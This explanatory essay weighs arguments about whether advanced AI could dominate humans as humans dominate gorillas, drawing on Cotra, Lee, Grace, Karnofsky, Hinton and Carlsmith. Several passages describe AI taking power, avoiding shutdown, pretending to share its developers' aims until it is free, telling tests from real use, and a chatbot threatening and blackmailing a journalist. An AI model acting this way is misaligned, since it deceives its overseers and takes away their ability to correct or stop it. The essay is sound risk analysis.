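An AI can affect the physical world through human helpers only while they are willing to help. If they stopped, the AI would also need some way to keep its computers running. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could keep running and growing in number if every human died. They would have to operate and repair power plants, mines, chip factories and robots, and build new ones. Cotra thinks AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could drive humanity to extinction, though it could gain a great deal of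 power sooner.

Cotra discussed when this might happen with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could do without people | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years |
| What holds back humanoid robots most | Their software | Their hands, cost and durability |
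| People needed alongside millions of robots | Possibly only thousands | Far more, perhaps tens of millions |

Lee also gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will never be self-sufficient. He points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and that a human body heals when injured and can work for decades. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would be useless for most work, however clever its software. Lee also cites small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown, but they are still not everywhere.

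Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that poor software is the main reason these robots are not very useful. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots more useful, and production could grow quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares also think software is the main obstacle.

A rough calculation shows why durability matters. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. If the robots last for decades, nearly all of these will still be working. Production in the tenth year will be about 5 million, or roughly 100,000 a week, so if each robot has to be scrapped after a week, only about 100,000 will be working at any time that year.

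Lee's other concern is knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chips are in short supply, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work much of it out by reading and experimenting.

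### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, including those who mine materials, make chips and maintain power lines. She is more concerned about how fast this number falls than about when it reaches zero. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might get by with a small number of coerced workers or willing helpers.

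Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor, for example, is cheaper than one that walks, as long as someone can bring it parts. If AI now depends on 30 million people and machines come to do 99 per cent of their work, AI will still need 300,000 people. That number would fall to 3,000 only if machines did 99.99 per cent of the work. Lee adds that the remaining jobs would be spread across the world, so a worker at a mine in Chile could not also repair a cable elsewhere.

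An AI might also need fewer skilled people before it needed fewer people overall. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions, so they need no expertise of their own. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the people, but he doubts people would put up with it.

An AI's need for human labour is therefore only a partial safeguard, because people can use it to stop the AI only if enough of them refuse to work at the same time. If the AI pays its workers well, or if they do not know who is giving the orders, they may have no reason to refuse.

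### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

A better test of whether AI can do physical work through people would have a current model direct workers through unfamiliar jobs by camera and earpiece, and compare their performance with that of workers who have only written instructions. It would also help to know how willing people are to follow an AI that no company backs, especially when its requests go against their interests.

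To track progress toward self-sufficiency, Cotra wants someone to map every step in producing chips, power and robots, count the people each step needs, and record how those numbers change. If they hardly fell over the next few years, that would count against her forecast. She would also watch how quickly robot hands improve. Testing robots in unfamiliar real buildings would be more informative than testing them in simulated kitchens, especially if the real-world tests ran for months and recorded every breakdown and repair.

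Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots grew quickly and they became cheap and easy to repair. Their hands could still be poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If only specialised robots improved rapidly, Cotra would count any steady fall in the human share of the work as support for her forecast, while Lee would take a shortage of humanoid robots as a sign that people were still needed for the last 1 per cent.

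In Cotra's other route to self-sufficiency, superintelligent AI invents tiny machines that copy themselves, as living cells do. Robot sales and factory surveys could not rule this out. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such technologies would be to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long development would take. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in size within weeks. The design assumes abundant robot labour, which Lee thinks is probably decades away.

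## Whether the comparison with other species carries over to AI

Even an AI that no longer needed human labour might not relate to humans as humans relate to gorillas. Critics of the comparison point out that humans have language and science, which gorillas lack, that AI systems did not evolve by competing for food and mates, and that people design, train and test these systems.

### A step that happens only once

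In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by acquiring symbolic language, which can represent complex ideas, and technology that each generation improves. In his view, both were steps from nothing to something, which nobody can repeat. For example, physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent being could only refine their predictions, a much smaller change than going from no physics to physics.

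Vinding concludes that people would understand AI better than chimpanzees understand human politics. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can study many kinds of minds, including ones more capable than their own. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gives the extreme example of a computer built around a star. People could work out how much computing it could do, and they know that no signal between two such computers could travel faster than light.

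This is a good answer to the claim that people could not understand AI at all, but understanding a rival in general terms does not give them power over it. A chess amateur loses to an engine despite knowing the rules and the engine's objective.

Human groups have also dominated others that had already taken both of Vinding's steps. The Tasmanians had language and inherited technology when the British arrived, as did the Mapuche when Chile took their land. Both lost to societies with larger populations and better weapons. One group can therefore gain power over another without having something the other lacks entirely, and AI could dominate humans by having more of what humans already have.

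Vinding says his argument does not justify complacency. He mainly disputes the idea that a single machine could suddenly surpass everyone else, and this part of his objection is much harder to answer. Human knowledge grew through exchanges among many people over thousands of years, so he doubts that a comparable improvement in one artificial "brain" would achieve as much on its own.

Vinding also uses chess to question how far an AI could surpass humans. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. He cites estimates that the best possible player would be rated about 3600. The best human would then be only about 700 points below perfect play, but more than 2,500 above a beginner.

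The figure of 3600 is doubtful, because the best programs are already rated at about that level. Even if it is right, a player 700 points behind can expect to score less than 2 per cent, so a gap that is modest relative to the whole scale can still decide nearly every game. Other tasks may leave more or less room for improvement. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no machine can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, and that forks are already nearly as good as they can be. She guesses that many important tasks leave a lot of room, but says this is an open question.

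### Whether AI would have a culture

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Neil Levy (2016) uses the fate of stranded explorers to argue that intelligence was necessary but not sufficient for human success. An AI that relied on processing power alone would lack cumulative culture, so it might be highly intelligent and still have little power over people.

Levy thinks humans evolved to copy one another even when they could do better by reasoning. In a 1993 experiment he describes, an adult used a rake with its teeth pointing down to pull in sweets, and many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and lost fewer sweets, while children tended to use it as the adult had. Copying the adult was less intelligent in this task, but a species that copies faithfully can preserve useful methods that nobody understands.

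Levy wrote before today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so begin with a large part of human culture. What they learn can also spread much faster than human knowledge, because a company can copy a trained AI as quickly as a file, while a person takes about twenty years to educate and much of what they know dies with them. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans both at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating.

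In Henrich's model of how groups lose skills, human groups need many learners to make up for imperfect copying. If AIs copied a skill exactly, one copy would be enough to preserve it. But exact copies do not vary, so copying alone would never improve the skill. To improve it, AIs would have to create variation by trying different things, as human inventors do.

Some human knowledge may also be missing from the text that AI learns from. Levy notes that part of culture may be practical know-how that books cannot convey. Grace gives the example of a factory owner, who benefits from the builders' knowledge without necessarily having it.

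*Limits to Learning* makes the related argument that an AI needs data that only trial and error can supply. The Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience within days because it could play unlimited practice games against itself. Nobody can practise this way in the real world, so an AI that tried to take over the world would have to learn from failed attempts, which people would notice.

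An AI would need data, but it might be able to get it without failing so visibly. Many skills that help in gaining power, such as negotiating, managing people and finding flaws in software, are also useful at work, so AI systems can practise them while doing ordinary jobs. Cortés had never overthrown an empire before he reached Mexico, but he had gained relevant experience in the conquest of Cuba. Copies of an AI can also pool their experience. A thousand copies that each work for one day gain almost three years of experience between them, though much of it will be repetitive.

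Levy accepts that AIs could develop a culture of their own and surpass present-day humans. He remains optimistic because groups reason better when their members disagree. People are better at finding flaws in other people's theories than in their own, so AIs would have a reason to keep humans around as a source of different views. This is weak protection, because Levy admits that AIs might simulate diverse opinions instead, and even if they could not, they might need far fewer than eight billion people to supply them. Plant breeders similarly keep the seeds of wild wheat for genetic diversity, but most of the land where it might grow is used for other things.

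The objection from culture is a good reason to doubt that a brilliant machine could gain power in isolation, but it offers little reassurance about AIs that learn from human writing, share what they discover and work throughout the economy.

### One AI or hundreds of millions

Ngo doubts that a single modern human, sent back to the Stone Age, could take over the world. The visitor would know about steel and electricity but would have no mines, factories or colleagues. Grace makes a similar point with two imagined people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the society around him, and much of it comes from the intelligence people have accumulated since Alice's time.

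Grace thinks many people confuse what one human can do with what a human society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann was one of them. Grace argues that we should not expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann to design better weapons than a hundred thousand people working together.

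Holden Karnofsky replies that there would be many AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), he assumes that developers create an AI around 2036 that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can do from a computer. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number of copies would be equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more copies.

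Round numbers show how the total becomes so large. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Running one copy for a year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, then takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much computing power, there would be only about 300,000, so the result depends heavily on how efficiently an AI runs.

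Hundreds of millions of copies of an AI would be less capable than the same number of different people at tasks where disagreement helps. Suppose the copies all forecast the same event, and half the variance in their errors comes from their shared training. Averaging their forecasts can remove only the other half, so however many copies there are, their average is no more accurate than that of two independent forecasters of the same ability. Copies can also share a weakness, like the one amateurs learned to exploit in the Go program KataGo. These limits matter less for work that can be divided into separate tasks, such as searching millions of lines of code for errors.

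Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies would work together against humans. If AIs had different aims, some of them might side with people, as the Tlaxcalans sided with the Spaniards. But the same example is a reason not to rely on division among AIs, because humans are divided too, and an AI could look for allies among them.

Karnofsky answers Ngo's doubt about a single AI, but he also changes the argument. He says that AIs of roughly human ability could win by outnumbering humans and having more resources, so the danger does not require AI to be much more intelligent than people. If he is right, the contrast between clever humans and strong gorillas is a poor guide to how AI might gain power. A better comparison would be a large and fast-growing population that people had invited into every part of the economy.

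### The drive to dominate

LeCun denies that the most intelligent people hold the most power, and he also denies that intelligent machines would want power. On social media he argued that evolution gave the drive to dominate to species with a social hierarchy, such as chimpanzees, baboons, wolves and humans, but not to orangutans, which are very intelligent but not social. He argues that engineers do not have to build this drive into AI, so he expects AI systems to be like brilliant employees who have no wish to replace their boss.

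A common reply is that an AI could seek power without any drive to dominate. Money, computing power and not being switched off are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other aim. Loggers destroy gorillas' habitat to get timber, not to dominate the gorillas. An AI that wanted to maximize a company's profits could likewise have a reason to take resources that people need.

This reply assumes that the AI has long-term aims. Grace observes that a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering money to invest in better chess. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that they hardly argue for their assumption that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligent AI without giving it the ability to pursue long-term goals.

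How far ahead an AI must look depends on how quickly it could gain power. Suppose an AI achieves one unit of its aim each year by ordinary means. It could instead spend *Y* years seeking power and achieve nothing meanwhile. With probability *p* it succeeds and achieves *k* units a year from then on. If it fails, people switch it off. If it cares equally about each of the next *H* years and not at all about later ones, it does better by seeking power only if *pk*(*H* − *Y*) exceeds *H*.

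| Yearly gain if it succeeds | Chance of success | Years spent seeking power | How far ahead the AI must look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90% | 10 | more than about 22 years |
| 2 times | 40% | 10 | seeking power is never worthwhile |
| 100 times | 10% | 10 | more than about 11 years |
| 100 times | 10% | 1 | more than about 13 months |

The figures are invented, but they show that "long-term" is relative. An AI's aims must extend beyond the time it needs to gain power, but if that takes only a year, an aim that extends little more than a year into the future may be enough. The second row shows why many long-term aims would still give an AI no reason to seek power. Grace notes that ruling the universe might help her find romance, but it would take so much effort that the idea is absurd. AIs might find it much easier to gain power than she would, but nobody has shown that it would be easy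 enough to be the best way to pursue most aims.

An AI could also behave as if it had an aim without using every available means to achieve it. A thermostat keeps a room warm but doesn't try to secure its power supply. Grace thinks many useful AI systems could fall somewhere between a thermostat and a relentless planner. Customers might prefer such systems, she thinks, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But The Argument points out that companies want "AI employees" that can work independently, and these would not be much use if they stopped caring about a project at the end of each day.

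LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for power. But his conclusion also requires that AI systems lack aims that would make power useful, and companies have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue a goal for months or years. It is still uncertain whether such systems will have aims of their own beyond the work they are given, and the reply to LeCun depends on whether they do.

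### People build AI, but gorillas did not build humans

Gorillas had no influence over what humans would want, whereas people choose what an AI learns from and which of its behaviour to reward, test it, and can decide not to release it. Carlsmith makes this point about the common comparison between AI and visitors from space, noting that "we get to build the aliens". This is probably the most important difference between the gorillas' position and ours, because it gives people a chance to prevent a conflict of aims.

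Grace is fairly hopeful about that chance. Someone listing everything humans value might forget something important, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. If AI learned human values as accurately, any remaining errors might be small, and small errors might be harmless, since people's values differ too.

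Faces are an easier case, however, because anyone can see whether a picture of one has a nose. Developers cannot see an AI's aims so directly, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. For example, an honest employee and an embezzler waiting for an opportunity may do the same work for years. Grace acknowledges that an AI might understand its situation and pretend to have the aims its developers intended until it was free to act on others. Karnofsky compares this to people who wait to revolt against their government until enough of them can act together to have a chance of winning.

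Testing has a statistical limit even if the AI is not pretending. If an AI passes 1,000 independent tests without behaving dangerously, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean up to about 3,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. If the AI can tell tests from real use, the true rate may be far higher.

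Dogs are a closer precedent for AI than gorillas are, because people shaped what dogs are like by breeding from tamer animals over many generations. But the breeders were more intelligent than the wolves they started with. A wolf could not work out that hiding its aggression would let it breed, whereas a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out something similar. No species is known to have deliberately shaped the aims of a more intelligent one.

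Developers must also be willing to act on what they find. The Argument describes how Microsoft's chatbot tried to threaten, blackmail or seduce a journalist. It notes that AI companies have repeatedly failed to make their products behave as intended, though some behaviour, such as answering simple arithmetic questions, is highly reliable. Competition gives companies a reason to release a system before they understand it. Still, a company that finds a problem can retrain the system or withhold it, and gorillas had no comparable choice about humans. The difference in origin is therefore a strong reason not to treat the fate of gorillas as a forecast, but it helps people only if they can detect dangerous aims before they give an AI much power.

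### Whether the less intelligent can stay in control

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, argues that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. The only exception he offers is a baby controlling its mother, which is possible because evolution has made the mother respond to the baby's needs.

Babies are a weaker exception than they seem to the pattern of the more intelligent dominating the less intelligent. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but its parents decide where it lives, what it eats and whether it sees a doctor. The parents therefore dominate the baby, who does well because they care about it. Hinton's later proposal to build something like maternal instincts into AI relies on AI caring about people in the same way.

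Parents and young children can also illustrate how hard it is for the weaker side to control a much more capable one. The Argument's review describes young children who lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that the parents can text each other. The reviewer thinks human plans to trap or deceive a superintelligent AI would resemble five-year-olds' plans to raid the cookies. However, much of a parent's advantage comes from experience, and some comes from owning the house and being able to pick the child up.

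There are better counterexamples to Hinton's claim than babies. Company executives direct slightly more intelligent engineers, though the law backs the executives' authority. Some fungi infect ants and make them climb a plant and bite onto it before they die, which helps the fungi spread their spores. These fungi have no brains, but evolution has fitted each to control one kind of animal. Levy suggests imagining people's fate in the hands of a toddler, who would need little intelligence to be dangerous with access to the right controls.

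Grace makes a related objection using companies. A large company can do things that no individual could, and its aims differ from the public's, yet people do not expect companies to destroy humanity. One reason may be that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. A company staffed entirely by AI would lack that safeguard.

Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, as Hinton points out, but this is also partly because few species control any other species. Leopards and chimpanzees, for example, do not control each other. If control is rare in both directions, the shortage of cases Hinton describes shows little about what happens when the gap in intelligence is large. His claim still counts against assuming that people would stay in charge by default. In the clearest human counterexamples, the more intelligent side accepts the arrangement or cares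 about the other side, and nobody can yet guarantee that an AI would do either.

### How the stronger treat the weaker

When one party dominates another, the weaker party's welfare depends on what the stronger party wants. This need not be bad, as a baby's situation shows. The philosopher David Hume described this kind of dependence in a section on justice in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

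Hume thought that people have rules of justice because those rules are useful in their circumstances. In a country with plenty of land but little water, for example, people might treat water as property and leave land free for all. If everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, nobody would need property. Hume then imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He concluded that people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but that justice would not strictly apply to them.

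*Hume on Resentment* explains that Hume thought a society requires some degree of equality, so humans and such creatures would not form one. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it, and human kindness would be their only protection. Hume thought animals were in this position in relation to humans. He added that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that the Indians were in the same position, and to abandon both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

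If AI came to dominate humans, people would be in the position of Hume's weaker creatures. They might still be treated well. Mountain gorillas have increased in number because some people decided to protect them, although gorillas cannot punish anyone who harms them. But gorillas also rely on some humans to restrain others, as rangers and courts restrain poachers. Humans might have similar protection if some powerful AIs cared about them and could restrain the rest.

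Hume's reasoning also suggests why it matters how long AI depends on human labour. People who maintain power stations can act on their resentment by stopping work, so an AI that needed them would have a practical reason to bargain with them and keep its agreements. That reason would weaken as machines took over the work. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected the rights of both humans and AIs, but he does not expect AIs to offer one if they can defeat humanity entirely.

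Even if AIs treated people kindly, people would have much less say over their future. Levy describes a possible future in which AIs protect humans as pampered pets. Human science and art would matter little beside what the AIs produced, and people might not understand how the AIs were helping them. A person could be healthy and comfortable in such a world and still object to it, as an adult might object to living forever under the care of good parents.

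In "Gentleness and the artificial Other", Carlsmith asks how humans should approach AI, given that it may be both a danger and a new kind of mind. He thinks the second species argument is useful but leaves out much of what an encounter between species can involve. One of his examples is the film-maker Craig Foster, who visited an octopus almost every day for much of her short life. She was wary at first, but eventually rode on his hand and let him stroke her. Foster could safely be gentle with her because she posed little threat to him.

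Carlsmith's other example is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell said he loved the bears, and he refused to carry bear spray or put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to rely on them to feel the same way about him. Carlsmith recommends both respect and caution towards AI, and argues that neither replaces the other.

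Unlike a bear, an AI could understand people very well. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be charming and perceptive, and to know people better than their friends or therapists do. But an AI could use this understanding to manipulate people as well as to help them, and AIs trained on human language may seem more humanlike than they are. A friendly manner is therefore poor evidence of how an AI would treat people it no longer needed.

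For now, AI systems are in the weaker position. People can copy, alter or delete them, and they have no legal means of objecting. Carlsmith thinks that some future AIs may be conscious and that their interests may matter morally. If so, humans would owe them at least the gentle treatment that Hume thought people owed to weaker creatures, even if they could never return it.
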